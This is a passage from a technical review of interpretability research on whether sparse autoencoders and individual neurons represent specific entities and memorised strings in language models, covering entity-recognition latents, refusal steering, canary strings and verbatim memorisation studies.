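| Retrain with other random seeds | The latent usually returns | The latent may also return |

The made-up string is the easiest check because it doesn't need a second language model. It should have the same length and format as the real string and appear in similar documents. The second check ideally compares two models whose training differed only in whether they saw the string, which researchers can arrange by planting strings in the training data. A model with random weights is a poor substitute because it also lacks all the other knowledge. If the latent appears in both models, it isn't evidence that the model that memorised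 the string has a feature for it, though that model might still have one.

To ablate the latent, the experimenter subtracts its contribution from the real activation and prompts the model to continue the string. Subtracting from the real activation keeps the autoencoder's other errors out of the test. If the memory is gone, the model should do no better than guessing at each character. Ablating other latents of similar strength would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from general damage to the model.

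A merged latent could pass a simple version of this test, because removing it would also remove "the current character is 7", which the model may need to look up the next character. One way to check is to put the whole string earlier in the prompt and ask the model to copy it. Copying depends on the current characters but not on the stored memory, so ablating a latent specific to the memory should impair recall much more than copying. If ablation has no effect, the model might still hold the memory in other directions or retrieve it in a later layer.

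Agreement across random seeds is limited evidence that a latent describes the model, because two autoencoders trained on thousands of copies of the same string could both learn it from the text. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because it is common even for ordinary latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of the same latent in another dictionary. Only 30% of latents were shared between two dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, and 42% between two smaller ones for Pythia 160M. The latents that fired least often were the least likely to be shared. Some unshared latents were still interpretable, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

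Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 that differed only in their random seeds. Unstable latents, which reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs, fired less than half as often as stable ones and were more likely to respond to fragments of words. Removing them did little damage to the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many to allow for their lower frequency. A latent for a random identifier could easily have these same properties.

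But the unstable latents from different runs occupied much the same region of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues showed, using artificial data with known features, that autoencoders could find the right region while dividing it up differently each time. A missing match between runs therefore doesn't prove that the feature is missing. The shared region is also large, with an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions, so finding it again would be weak evidence about any one string.

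Too little training text can also make autoencoders learn different latents. Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one common design, only 2% of the latents closely matched after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million, even though reconstruction was already near its final quality. Muhamed and colleagues' physics set had 13.9 million tokens. They started from a trained dictionary, which should make their latents more consistent, but a new latent for a string would not have that advantage.

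## What has been found for famous and obscure names?

Sparse autoencoders find latents for famous people. Templeton and colleagues give examples from Claude 3 Sonnet for Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart, Albert Einstein, Rosalind Franklin and Kobe Bryant. Chan expected such a latent for a name like Michael Jordan. There is far less evidence about obscure people, and much of the research on names is instead about whether a model recognises a name at all.

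### Latents for individual people

These latents seem to represent the person and not just the tokens of the name. The texts that most strongly activate the Thatcher latent include a memory of watching her enter Downing Street, and those for Earhart include a description of her disappearance in 1937. But Templeton and colleagues drew these examples from the 20 texts that activate each latent most strongly, so the examples are weak evidence about what activates it more weakly. They scored in detail how specifically four latents fire, and none of the four was for a person.

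A name that has a dedicated latent also activates several others. On the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active latent was the one for the bridge itself. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to famous landmarks. The name of an obscure bridge could activate most of the same kinds of latent without having one of its own. The activation would then look well explained even though no latent identified the bridge.

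The best evidence that a person's latent affects the model's answers comes from a question about Kobe Bryant. Sonnet was asked for the capital of the state where he played basketball. Researchers set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how much this reduced Sonnet's tendency to answer "Sacramento" rather than "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects were for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the question was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers latents again had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect.

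So the Bryant latent does affect Sonnet's output about Bryant. The experiment doesn't explain how Sonnet gets from Bryant to the Lakers, and the team describes the example as somewhat cherry-picked. The example also shows that relevant latents are easy to overlook, since the Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the prompt and the California latent was 97th.

### Latents that mark a name as known

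Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for latents that fire on any name a model has learned facts about, or on any name it hasn't. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had Gemma 2 2B and 9B complete statements about their attributes, such as who directed a film. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right, counted it as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and discarded the cases in between. They acknowledge that some labels will be wrong, since a model can guess an attribute correctly or have learned facts about an entity other than the ones tested.

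The team ran the public Gemma Scope dictionaries on the last token of each name. They scored every latent in every layer as follows:

```
score for one type = share of known entities that activate the latent
                     − share of unknown entities that activate it
overall score      = lowest of the scores for the four types
```

In a made-up example, a latent that fires on 80% of known players and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.75 for players, the difference between the two shares. If it scores 0.30 for songs and higher for films and cities, its overall score is the lowest of the four, 0.30. The team reversed the subtraction to find latents for unknown entities, and excluded any latent that fired on more than 2% of random tokens. The best latents were in the middle layers.

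In Gemma 2 2B, the top-ranked "known" latent fires on "Michael Jordan", the film "12 Angry Men" and the song "Yellow Submarine". The top-ranked "unknown" latent fires on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The real and invented titles share most of their words, so the latents must depend on the combination of words.

The end of a famous name is easy to guess, so the team checked whether these latents simply track how predictable the tokens are. On ordinary web text, the correlation in Gemma 2 2B between activation and the token's probability was 0.067 for the "known" latent and about zero for the "unknown" one.

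They also tried 283 songs from after the models' training cutoff, and repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the share of these songs that activated each latent:

| Latent | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Known" | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| "Unknown" | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The differences are in the expected direction, but the latents are far from perfect detectors. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the new songs activated neither latent. This could be partly due to the test, since a new song can have the same title as an older one.

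### Recognising a name is not identifying a person

The "known" latent fires on Michael Jordan, LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine". Its activation indicates that the model recognises the name, but not which one it is. A yes-or-no signal carries at most one bit of information, whereas identifying one of the 7,487 players takes about 13 bits.

The search could not have found a latent dedicated to one person because of how it scored latents. If the model knows 2,000 of the players, a perfect latent for Michael Jordan would fire on only one of them, scoring 0.0005 for players and zero for films, cities and songs. So these results aren't evidence against dedicated latents either.

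In the terms of the *Fact Finding* posts, "this name is known" is a macrofeature. It is true of many names and helps the model with all of them, since it affects whether an answer is likely to be right. The "known" latent fires on 0.6% of tokens, whereas a concept had to occur only about once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance of a latent in Anthropic's largest dictionary. An autoencoder could therefore easily learn to recognise familiarity and still have no latents for most familiar people.

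Conversely, a model might have memorised only the county judge's date of birth. The judge would still fail the two-attribute test for a known entity, and his name might not activate the "known" latent.

### How much do these latents affect the answer?

Chat models often decline to answer when they don't know something. Ferrando and colleagues tested whether their latents affect these refusals by adding a latent's direction to the activations while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model refuse almost every time. Adding the "known" direction slightly reduced refusals and, in one case, made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player. When the team prevented the model's layers from writing the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply. The dictionaries came from the base model,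 so chat training seems to have built on a signal already present in that model.

The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the "unknown" latent raised refusals but the "known" latent did not lower them.

Part of the effect may come from changes in attention. The attention heads that copy facts to the position where the model answers attend less to unknown names. Adding the "unknown" latent reduced attention to known names too. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, it did so significantly more than nine or ten of the ten random latents tested. In Gemma 2 9B, it had a significantly larger effect than only one of the ten, although the second-best "unknown" latent had a larger effect than nine.

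These interventions were very strong, adding a vector about twice as long as the activation itself. Gemma 2 2B's replies about Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model, changed with the steering strength. Without steering, the model answered that he was born in Berlin. At a strength of 200, it replied that it had no access to such information. At 500, which is within the range the team used for its main results, it called him a professional soccer player, and at 700 its reply began with stray punctuation.

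Experiments on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku are broadly consistent with these findings and connect recognition to particular people. The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the MLP layers' outputs instead of rebuilding a single activation. They asked Haiku which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't know, and traced which latents led it to apologise instead of answering. A group of "can't answer" latents appeared to be on by default in any conversation with a user, and latents for unfamiliar names strengthened them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, latents related to Jordan activated latents for known entities and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" group.

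So in this case Haiku had identity latents that fed into recognition latents. When the researchers turned up the "known answer" latents in the question about Batkin, Haiku named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess.

In an example from the same work, Haiku wrongly credited Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with a famous paper on image recognition. Several of the latents for known names and answers were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Recognising Karpathy's name had apparently been enough to switch off the default refusal, although Haiku could not name one of his papers.

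Some interventions failed, however. Activating the "unknown name" latents in the question about Jordan did not produce a refusal, and most of the successful interventions required setting the latents far above their values on the original prompts.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined this problem directly for the two Gemma 2 2B latents. They reproduced the difference between known and unknown entities and the strong steering effect. Then they paired each question about an unknown entity with a similar one about a known entity, and copied the latent's value from the first to the second. This keeps the latent at values it really takes. They measured the result as a share of the natural difference:

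```
share transferred = (refusals after copying − refusals before)
                    / (refusals on unknown − refusals on known)
```

Here a "refusal" is any reply that gives no real answer because the model expresses uncertainty, declines or questions the premise. Suppose the model refuses 80% of questions about unknown entities and 10% of those about known ones. If copying the latent's value raises the refusal rate for known entities to 17%, the latent has transferred a tenth of the difference. Che and Li found that this share was small for both published latents. A separate direction for refusing instructions had clear effects at natural values, so the method can detect an effect.

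The two latents therefore track whether Gemma knows a name, but probably contribute little to whether it refuses. Refusals fell sharply when Ferrando and colleagues removed the "unknown" direction, but this does not contradict the finding, because they removed the direction throughout the model and not only the latent's normal value in one layer.

The rest of the signal may lie outside these latents. Che and Li also tested a direction computed without an autoencoder, the average difference between activations on known and unknown entities. In Llama, copying the value along this direction transferred much of the behaviour, but removing it had little effect. Gemma showed the opposite pattern. A model might hold the same information in several places, in which case removing one copy would change little.

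### A neuron for each famous name

Individual neurons may give more direct access to some names than latents do. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for MLP neurons that each respond to one entity. They call these "entity cells", after the old neuroscience idea that a person might have one brain cell for their grandmother.

They chose 200 popular entities, starting with countries, cities and widely known people and then adding the most popular subjects from PopQA, a set of questions based on Wikidata. They gave seven models prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. To make neurons comparable, they expressed each activation relative to that neuron's usual range on 399 generic prompts. They then ranked the neurons by

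```
S = (average activation)² / (standard deviation across prompts)
```

A neuron with an average of 6 scores 72 if its standard deviation is 0.5, but only 12 if its standard deviation is 3. The highest-scoring neuron became the candidate for each entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest results, 99% of the candidates were in the first six of 28 layers, roughly where Pythia combined the parts of athletes' names.

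In the first causal test, Yona and colleagues multiplied the candidate neuron's activation by factors from 1 down to −3 and measured how well the model still recalled facts about the entity. For Barack Obama's neuron, the recall score fell from 1.0 to 0.123 at a factor of −3, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. A factor of zero would remove the neuron's contribution, but a factor of −3 reverses it and triples its size, so the result may overstate how much the model normally depends on the neuron.

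Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed this test, meaning that suppression substantially impaired recall of that entity without disrupting the model in general. The pass rate was lower for people (26 of 48) than for places (56 of 82). The candidates for George Washington, Mark Twain and Muhammad Ali all failed, so fame doesn't guarantee a neuron of this kind.

The second test checked whether activating one neuron could make the model answer a question about an entity without seeing its name. The team replaced the name in the question with "X", gave the token X the average activations of all the entities, and set one neuron to a value typical of the missing entity. For example, they asked who the spouse of X is while activating Obama's neuron. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely tokens.

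There were 262 questions about the 131 entities that had passed the first test. With the real name in place, the model got 109 of them right, and the main comparison uses only those 109:

| What the team put at X | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| The average entity only | 1.8% |
| The average entity plus another entity's neuron | 1.8% |
| The average entity plus the right neuron | 63.3% |

This is a large effect for one neuron, and activating up to five helped with only one more entity. But the 63.3% corresponds to 69 answers, about a quarter of the original 262, because the model often failed even when it could see the name. The team tried nine strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the normal difference from the average, and kept the one that worked best, which they acknowledge may make the result optimistic.

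### Are these neurons really specific?

A neuron ranks higher if it fires strongly and consistently on one entity, but firing on others doesn't lower its rank. Some neurons appear twice in the full list of candidates. One is the top neuron for both Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, another for both Japan and the Empire of Japan, and a third for both Troy and Helen of Troy. These neurons may respond to a shared word or to a broader topic. Many of the other entities are single common words, such as the films "Up" and "Cars", so the list is not a pure test of how a model combines the parts of a name.

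However, most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" in several languages. This is good evidence that at least some of the neurons respond to the entity rather than to one exact spelling. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, 190 of the 200 entities kept the same top neuron, and 123 passed the suppression test.

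The evidence is weaker for other models. In Qwen3-8B, the top neurons were again in early layers, but suppressing and activating them gave less consistent results. The next table compares the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with four models from other families. To pass the activation test here, an entity's neurons had to restore at least 30% of the answer's normal probability and clearly outperform the controls.

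| Model | Passed suppression, of 200 | Of those, also passed activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 33 | 12 |

In the team's OLMo example, suppressing the target's neuron also damaged recall of the control entity, so even the OLMo results are less specific to the target than they appear. Google DeepMind found that different facts about Michael Jordan depended mostly on different neurons in Pythia, which differences between model families might also explain.

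Yona and colleagues chose popular entities, so their study does not test obscure ones. There is reason to doubt that the pattern extends to them, because Qwen2.5-7B has only about 19,000 neurons in each MLP, or about 114,000 in the first six layers, and these must also handle grammar, code and everything else. The four categories that Ferrando and colleagues studied (players, films, cities and songs) contain almost 35,000 entities, and a model encounters many other kinds. A few hundred or a few thousand very famous names could each have their own neuron, but the county judge would almost certainly have to share neurons with other entities.

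### Does finding a name require an autoencoder?

If a single neuron can represent Barack Obama, there may be no need to train a dictionary to find a unit that does. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general case for working with neurons. It examines whether circuits, the small sets of units that produce a given behaviour, have to be larger when they are made of neurons than when they are made of latents.

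Their main test was whether Llama 3.1 8B chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". They ranked units by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the top ones, and replaced the rest with their average values. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's outputs, each of which mixes many neurons together. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better estimate of each neuron's effect as well, about 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the model's normal preference, a result comparable to that of circuits built from MLP autoencoders.

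They also traced how the chat version of Llama answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with large effects and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model answered with the capitals of other states.

The "Dallas" group contains two neurons. According to their automatic descriptions, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, so neither is specific to Dallas. Llama may identify even a well-known city like Dallas through a combination of less specific neurons.

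Neurons have one clear advantage over sparse autoencoder features for studying rare items. They are part of the model, so they leave no reconstruction error and need no separate training text. If the model uses certain neurons to recall a fact about an obscure county judge, researchers can examine those neurons however rarely his name appears in text.

Researchers could find the right neurons and still struggle to interpret them. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to understand easily. Their automatic descriptions also have to predict when a neuron fires in general. A description that fits its behaviour on ordinary text would probably never mention the judge, so researchers might be unable to tell from the description whom the neuron identifies.

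The verb test doesn't settle this, because agreement is a general rule and the capital of Texas is a very common fact. Yona and colleagues also didn't compare their neurons with autoencoder latents for the same 200 entities. For a few famous names in Qwen2.5-7B, an autoencoder looks unnecessary for finding an internal component tied to the entity. In Llama and Mistral, where single neurons mostly failed the activation test, a latent that combines many neurons might do better.

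### Obscure people

No study appears to have measured how the chance of finding a dedicated latent changes with a person's fame, or searched for latents for obscure people whom the model demonstrably knows something about. Anthropic's frequency curves suggest that few latents would be found for obscure people, but the curves don't cover people's names. Names could behave differently because the model has to identify a person by combining parts that also occur in other names, whereas a single-word concept needs only a few tokens.

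A well-known entity can also have a rare name. Che and Li found that a model was less accurate when prompts referred to a known entity by a rare alias instead of its common name. Strengthening the familiarity signal, by setting the "known" latent to its value on the common name, did not restore the lost accuracy. So a model can store a good deal of information about someone and still fail to retrieve it from an unusual name.

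A test on obscure people would have to separate those the model knows slightly from those it doesn't know at all, because a missing latent is evidence against the autoencoder only if the model knows the person. Ferrando and colleagues set aside every entity for which the model got exactly one attribute right. Some of those were lucky guesses, but the rest are the closest examples in this research to someone the model knows slightly, like the county judge.

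## What has been found for text memorised word for word?

Memorisation is easier to confirm for long random strings than for facts about obscure people. A model could guess the county judge's birth month correctly, but if it reproduces a long random identifier that isn't in the prompt, it must have stored the string.

This makes such strings the cleanest test for a sparse autoencoder, but searches found no published attempt to find latents for a canary string, or any other random string, in a model that can recite it. The available evidence comes from experiments on how models memorise text and from a few uses of autoencoders on related problems.

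### Models that recite a canary string

Gemini 3 Pro can reliably output the BIG-bench canary string, according to *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post written soon after the model's release in November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 can also reproduce it, as could the earlier models GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. There seems to be no comparable published test of newer models. Testers also have to make sure the model isn't looking the string up on the web, which happened in the first attempt with Llama.

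According to the post, the result suggests that Google trained on a broad set of benchmark data. But the string also appears in blog posts and discussions about benchmarks, so the models could have learned it there. Google tries to remove text that contains the benchmark questions themselves, rather than filtering on canary strings. Either way, these models have stored an arbitrary string, though outsiders don't know how many copies were in each model's training data.

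Newer evidence concerns the benchmarks used to test models. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives leakage into training data as one reason for dropping a popular coding benchmark. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models (models that have not been fine-tuned) reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that are not in their input. But a test question is mostly ordinary language, so a model can fill in much of it without having memorised every word, which it can't do with a random identifier.

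### What a random string requires at each step

Take an invented string of twelve tokens, each a single hexadecimal digit. (Real models often group several characters into one token.)

```
position   1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  10  11  12
digit      7  c  0  4  7  e  b  1  7  c   9   2
```

Suppose a model has memorised this string and 999 others of the same length. At position 10 it has just read "c" and must predict "9". The current digit doesn't determine the next one, because the "c" at position 2 is followed by "0". The last two digits don't either, since "7 c" occurs in both places. The last three would be enough within this string, but three hexadecimal digits have only 4,096 combinations, and the thousand strings contain 9,000 places where three digits are followed by a fourth, so each combination would occur about twice on average. Five digits have about a million combinations, so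 the chance of finding the same five elsewhere in the collection is under 1%.

The model could therefore use the last five or so digits as the key for each step, without ever representing the whole string. Or it could recognise the string early on, then track which string it is and the current position in it. This takes only about 14 bits: ten to identify the string among a thousand and nearly four for the position. The string itself contains 48 bits, but most of them can stay in the weights until the model predicts the next digit.

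The table lists properties that might be present in the activation at position 10. Nobody has tested these latents on such a string, so the last column is a guess based mainly on how common each property is in ordinary text.

| Information | Possible latent | Would an ordinary dictionary have it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This is an identifier | "hexadecimal text" | Probably |
| The current digit is "c" | "the token c" | Probably |
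| The model is reciting | "memorised text" | Possibly |
| It is this string and no other | a dedicated latent | Only if the string is very common |
| This is the tenth digit | "tenth character of an identifier" | Unclear |
| The next digit is "9" | "next token is 9" | Probably, in late layers |

A dictionary with only the first three of these latents gives the same reconstruction at positions 2 and 10, apart from differences in strength, because all three latents fire in both places. The reconstruction therefore doesn't show whether "0" or "9" comes next. A person reading the latents would correctly conclude that the model is reciting a memorised identifier, but couldn't tell which one.

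Whether the model would fail on this reconstruction depends on the layer. In an early layer, the model may not yet have combined the digits into a key. If the reconstruction preserves the current digit at every position, attention in later layers can still collect the previous digits and do the lookup. In a late layer, the lookup may already be over, so a general "next token is 9" latent would be enough for the right answer. The loss would do the most damage in the layers between, where the activation contains the key but not yet the answer. A model could therefore pass a substitution test at one layer even if no layer's dictionary has a latent for the string.

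The two ways of storing the string also differ in how often a latent would be useful. A latent for the whole string could be useful on up to twelve tokens in every copy. If the model uses a separate key for each step, a latent for one key would be useful on only one token per copy. By the frequency argument for ordinary concepts, the string would then need roughly twelve times as many copies before each step got its own latent.

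There is some evidence for a general signal of recitation. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, compare the model with a reference model that has seen less of the text in question. For each token they calculate

```
ω = log p(token, model) − log p(token, reference)
```

If the model gives "9" a probability of 98% and the reference model gives each of sixteen possible digits an equal probability, ω is about 4 bits. For a word that both models predict easily, ω is close to zero. In pairs of models that differed only in whether their training included certain canaries, ω was very good at identifying the tokens whose predictions improved most when the canaries were included.

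Across twelve combinations of models and datasets, the top 10% of tokens accounted for between 30% and 89% of the total positive signal. In a model fine-tuned on maths problems, tokens with a positive signal came in runs averaging only 1.64 tokens. Recall in ordinary text thus seems to depend mostly on a few tokens. A random string, by contrast, should show a strong signal on nearly every digit once the model has recognised it.

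Zhang and colleagues then built linear probes that use a single token's activation to flag where recall is likely. Correcting the activation only at those places reduced verbatim reproduction about as well as strong existing methods. They computed the probes from many memorised passages together, so the result supports a shared "memorised text" signal but is not evidence of a direction for any particular passage.

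How much memory seems to survive also depends on how researchers score recall. *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most common test gives a model the start of a training passage, usually 50 tokens, and checks whether it produces the rest exactly. Also counting near matches reveals considerably more memorisation. For a random string, a near match is strong evidence, since the odds of guessing exactly eleven of twelve hexadecimal digits are about 1 in 1.6 trillion. If a model running on a reconstruction gets each digit right 95% of the time, it will produce all twelve correctly only 54% of the time, so an exact-match test would greatly exaggerate the damage.

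### How much repetition does it take?

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, planted text in the training data of Pythia models. They continued training a partly trained model twice on the same data, adding the planted text in only one run, which produced two nearly identical models. They used 100 passages of 256 tokens published after Pythia's training data was collected, and made a second version of each passage by shuffling its tokens.

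One exposure was not enough for a model to learn a long sequence. Huang and colleagues put a passage in a single batch, trained for 200 steps, and measured the longest stretch the model could continue correctly. With 128 examples in the batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model peaked at about 12 tokens on the original passages. On shuffled text it peaked at about 5, whatever the batch size. Larger batches made recall of the original passages worse, and Pythia's actual training used batches of 1,024. They conclude that models smaller than 6.9 billion parameters are extremely unlikely to memorise an arbitrary sequence from one exposure in ordinary training.

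Some sequences that a model seems to have learned from a single copy have other explanations. The team checked the rarest 6% of a set of sequences that the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce word for word. Just over half were templates whose variable parts were usually in the prompt, and others were variants of more common text or simple patterns such as ordered numbers. In some cases, a version of the model saved before training reached the sequence could already produce it. This is another reason to use random strings, to which such explanations mostly don't apply.

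With repeated exposure, models that had trained for longer before the experiment memorised longer sequences. The 2.8-billion-parameter model memorised more after 20 exposures than the 160-million-parameter model did after 40. Original passages were usually easier to memorise than shuffled ones, so general knowledge of language helps a model to memorise. However, models that had trained for longer also recited longer stretches of shuffled text.

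*Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) reports that random strings with higher entropy, meaning less predictable tokens, were easier to memorise. This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues' finding, but the two experiments made different comparisons. Huang and colleagues compared real text with scrambled text at fairly realistic frequencies. The 2024 experiment compared random strings with one another, and put the same 256-token string into a new piece of Wikipedia text at every training step. One possible reason for its result is that short runs repeat constantly in a string with only two symbols, so the model needs many more of the preceding tokens to identify its position in the string. With a larger alphabet, a few recent tokens are enough.

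In other settings, a handful of copies has been enough for a model to memorise text. One experiment in *The Secret Sharer* inserted a phrase of eight randomly chosen words into 500 megabytes of Wikipedia text. After five insertions, the model that predicted ordinary text best had memorised the phrase well enough for an attacker to extract it. Other models that were nearly as good at prediction had memorised it less.

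The number of copies is a poor guide by itself, as Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, found at OpenAI. They fine-tuned models to rewrite emails and planted four-digit codes in some of the answers. They measured memorisation with a score called exposure, which depends on where the true code ranks by probability among all 10,000 possible codes:

```
exposure = log₂(10,000) − log₂(rank)
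```

A code ranked first scores about 13.3, and one ranked hundredth scores about 6.6. When Qwen3-1.7B trained on a mixture of codes with between 2 and 64 copies each, even codes with two copies scored well above the baseline, and the model could recite many of those with four. But when every code had two copies, the codes scored no better than the baseline. Codes that appeared late in training also left a stronger trace, sometimes stronger than that of earlier codes with many more copies.

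It mattered even more whether the code was also visible in the email that the model was rewriting. If it was, the model learned to copy the code and could not recall it once the researchers removed it from the input, even after many repetitions in training. When the code was hidden during training, recall could become reliable. Many copies in the training data therefore don't prove that a model has memorised an identifier, and researchers can't distinguish recall from copying if the prompt already contains it.

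### Where the memory sits during recall

Huang and colleagues also investigated which activations a model relies on when it recites a memorised passage. In the prompt that triggers the passage, they replaced one token's activation in one layer with an activation from unrelated text. If the model then failed to produce a later token of the passage, that token depended on the replaced activation.

The share of tokens that depended on the prompt in this way fell as the recitation went on. Many tokens instead followed the structure of the sentence, as when a closing bracket depends on the opening one. Most of the tokens that did depend on the prompt relied on representations from the middle layers. The team found no single activation in the prompt that held the whole continuation. They describe the trigger as a set of abstract states spread over several tokens, with ordinary language modelling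 filling in the rest.

This test probably understates the role of memory, for two reasons. First, when the model generates the twentieth token of a passage, its input also includes the nineteen it has already recited. The researchers left those in place, and they may be enough on their own to retrieve the next one. Second, the prompt may contain the same information at several tokens, in which case replacing one of them would change nothing.

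In a second experiment, the team copied activations from the model that had memorised a passage into the paired model that had never seen it. Copying the final layer's activation made the second model produce the right next token 85% of the time. But activations from a single layer rarely led it to produce more than one or two memorised tokens, and by four tokens the success rate was close to zero. One would expect this if an activation holds only the current step of a recitation and the rest is in weights that the second model lacks.

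They also checked how much of the work the second model's own components could do. For an MLP, they compared how often three versions of the transplant produced the next memorised token:

```
share = (input copied − neither copied) / (output copied − neither copied)
```

Suppose the success rate is 10% when the team copies neither the MLP's input nor its output, 35% when they copy its input and 60% when they copy its output. The share is then (35 − 10)/(60 − 10), or half, meaning that the MLP not trained on the passage, given the right input, produces half the gain that the other model's MLP would. In the actual experiment, the share was above 50% for most MLP and attention layers. It fell to about 30% in a few early ones, which the team thinks probably store some of the memorised information. The team had first excluded about a quarter of the memorised tokens because the second model could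 already predict them.

These detailed measurements come mainly from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, though the dependence on the prompt looked similar in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Larger models may have more room to store memorised text separately.

If recall of a memorised passage depends on general features such as sentence structure, topic and style, a sparse autoencoder may preserve the passage without making it easy to identify. An ordinary dictionary probably has latents for many of these features, because they are common in all kinds of text. The model might then continue a memorised novel quite well from the autoencoder's reconstruction, even if the dictionary has no latent for that novel. But those same latents would fire on many other texts. An autoencoder also processes one token's activation at a time, so if the trigger is spread over several tokens, no latent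 at a single position can represent all of it. To identify the passage, an investigator would have to notice the right combination of ordinary latents over a stretch of text.

Less of the good news applies to the worked string. It has no syntax to help a model predict it, and general features can do little more than identify it as hexadecimal text. Huang and colleagues found that tokens in sequences without clear structure depended on more of the prompt, especially its rarer tokens. Even their shuffled text consisted of ordinary words, which have meanings and associations that hexadecimal digits lack. An autoencoder could preserve the opening of a famous novel but still lose a canary string.

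### Steering a model away from famous books

*Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (Suri, Anand and Bhaskar, 2025) comes closest to testing latents on memorised text. The researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 9B for the first few lines of 40 well-known books, including *Moby Dick* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They scored each answer by finding the longest series of words that also appeared in the same order in the real opening, allowing gaps, and dividing its length by the opening's length.

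In each of 100 runs, they randomly chose a layer (9, 20 or 31), one of its 131,072 latents and a steering strength between −100 and 100, then added the latent's direction to the activations at that strength. Recall dropped considerably in all three layers when the strength was above 50 or below −50. No particular latent stood out. The team concludes that almost any strong enough disturbance reduces memorisation.

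This result is very weak evidence about whether Gemma's dictionaries have latents for these books. If each of the three dictionaries had one dedicated latent for every book, 100 random draws would have only about a 3% chance of including any of them. Finding such latents would require looking at which ones fire while Gemma recites a book, but the team deliberately chose latents without regard to what they represent.

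Strong steering also changes much more than memory. On a separate paraphrasing task, a standard score for similarity of meaning fell from 59 without steering to 42 when the team steered layer 9, and to 50 when they steered layer 31. Steering later layers did less harm, and on several reasoning tests steering layer 31 left performance close to normal. Suri and colleagues therefore recommend later layers for reducing memorisation. Asked for the beginning of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, a model steered with a San Francisco latent wrote about a chilly, foggy morning in that city, but it may still have had the real opening stored. The method would therefore be a poor way to find where a memory is.

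*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) uses an autoencoder to describe which kinds of training data a reward model has memorised. A reward model scores answers by how much people would prefer them, and learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers trained the autoencoder on the difference between the two answers' representations. It had at most 32 latents, so it could pick up only broad categories of training data and could not isolate a stored example.

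### What is in the reconstruction error?

If a dictionary has no latent for a string, the information about it may end up in the reconstruction error, x − x′. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this error in public dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B and found that it is far from random noise.

They fitted a single matrix B that predicts the error directly from the activation:

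```
x − x′ ≈ B x
```

In the basketball example, the error lay exactly along the direction for the missing player. A matrix that projects activations onto that direction gives exactly this error. If a dictionary always misses the same direction, its error along that direction is therefore perfectly predictable from the activation.

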